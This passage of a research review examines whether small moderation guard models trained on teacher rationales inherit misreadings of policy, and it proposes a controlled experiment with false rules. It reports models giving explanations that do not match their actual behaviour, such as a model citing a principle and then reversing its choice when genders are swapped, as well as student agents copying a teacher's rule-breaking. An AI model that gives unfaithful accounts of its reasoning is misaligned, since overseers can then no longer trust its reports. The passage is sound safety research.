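Much of that information doesn't depend on self-knowledge, and a sensible explanation from another model evidently gives a predictor most of what it needs. When the researchers replaced a model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the score fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 points. The GPT-5 models scored 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with another model's.

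Some explanations made prediction worse. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in 15.1% of cases for Qwen 3 0.6B and 12.9% for Gemma 3 1B, both in the size range of a small guard model, compared with about 7% for frontier models. Scores were lowest on moral dilemmas, averaging 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve and cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders. Moderation resembles those dilemmas more than it resembles diagnosing diabetes, so explanations of moderation verdicts may be less reliable than average.

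A rationale-first guard can also give a verdict that doesn't follow from its reasoning. *ConsisGuard* (2026) scores whether the verdict follows from the reasoning separately from whether the reasoning applies the policy correctly, and discards teacher rationales that score poorly. For *GSPR* (2025), two computer science students read all of a guard's answers on OpenAI's moderation benchmark. They found most of the reasoning valid and based on the policy, but misinterpreting the policy was among the three main causes of the guard's errors.

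### The missing test of inherited misreadings

None of these studies shows a moderation student learning a particular misreading from its teacher's rationales, and no other published study seems to. The closest evidence comes from other tasks.

In mathematics, a student model did pick up a habit from rationales. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* reports that a student trained on solutions written with the answer shown stated answers early in its own work, even though it was not shown them. It did so 9.4 points more often than a student trained on solutions written without the answer, even on 387 problems that both solved correctly. But stating an answer early is a writing habit, and a false belief about a rule might not spread in the same way. *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation* reports that removing or misaligning a teacher's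 rationales substantially lowers a classifier's accuracy, but this doesn't show what a consistently false rationale would teach.

Students can also pick up a teacher's flaw without seeing any written reasons. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026), researchers trained student agents on two teachers' actions alone, with the rest of the conversations removed. Students of the teacher prone to breaking rules often broke them too, while the other teacher's students did not. An experiment on rationales therefore has to keep every label correct, because students could otherwise learn the misreading from the labels.

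The test would give three students the same posts and the same correct labels. One gets no reasons, one gets correct policy reasons, and one gets reasons based on a false rule, such as "the policy bans slurs in any context". For the false reasons to support correct labels, the two rules have to agree on every training post and disagree on the test posts:

| Use | Post | Correct rule | False rule |
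|---|---|---|---|
| Training | "Get out of here, you X." | unsafe | unsafe |
| Training | "My manager was rude today. Where do I report him?" | safe | safe |
| Test | "My manager called me an X today. Where do I report him?" | safe | unsafe |

If $q$ is the share of quoted slurs that a student flags, the harm from false reasons is $q_{\text{false}} - q_{\text{none}}$, and the benefit of correct reasons is $q_{\text{none}} - q_{\text{correct}}$. Testing the students on ordinary posts would check whether they are otherwise equally accurate.

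Testing one false rule isn't enough. The student trained without reasons may already flag nearly every quotation, since "X means unsafe" is the simplest rule that fits its labels, and false reasons could then hardly increase the number flagged. False reasons might also just make a student stricter about everything. A second rule that errs in the other direction, such as "the policy allows polite posts", would help with both problems. If students trained on the first rule flag more quotations and students trained on the second pass more polite abuse, a general change in strictness can't explain both results.

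The experiment would also need many repeated runs. If over-flagging varied between runs as much as it did in the Fiddler AI experiment, nine runs of each student would measure the difference between two students to within about 15 points either way. Narrowing that margin to 5 points would take about 70 runs of each, which is feasible because the students are small.

A realistic teacher gives the false reason only some of the time, so the researchers should also vary how many of the rationales are false. *ErrOPD* (2026) suggests that they shouldn't stop training early. It fine-tuned teachers to make deliberate errors, then used on-policy distillation, in which the student learns from the teacher's feedback on the student's own outputs. A rare error could still reach the student late in training, and only in some runs, so a short experiment with a single run might miss it.
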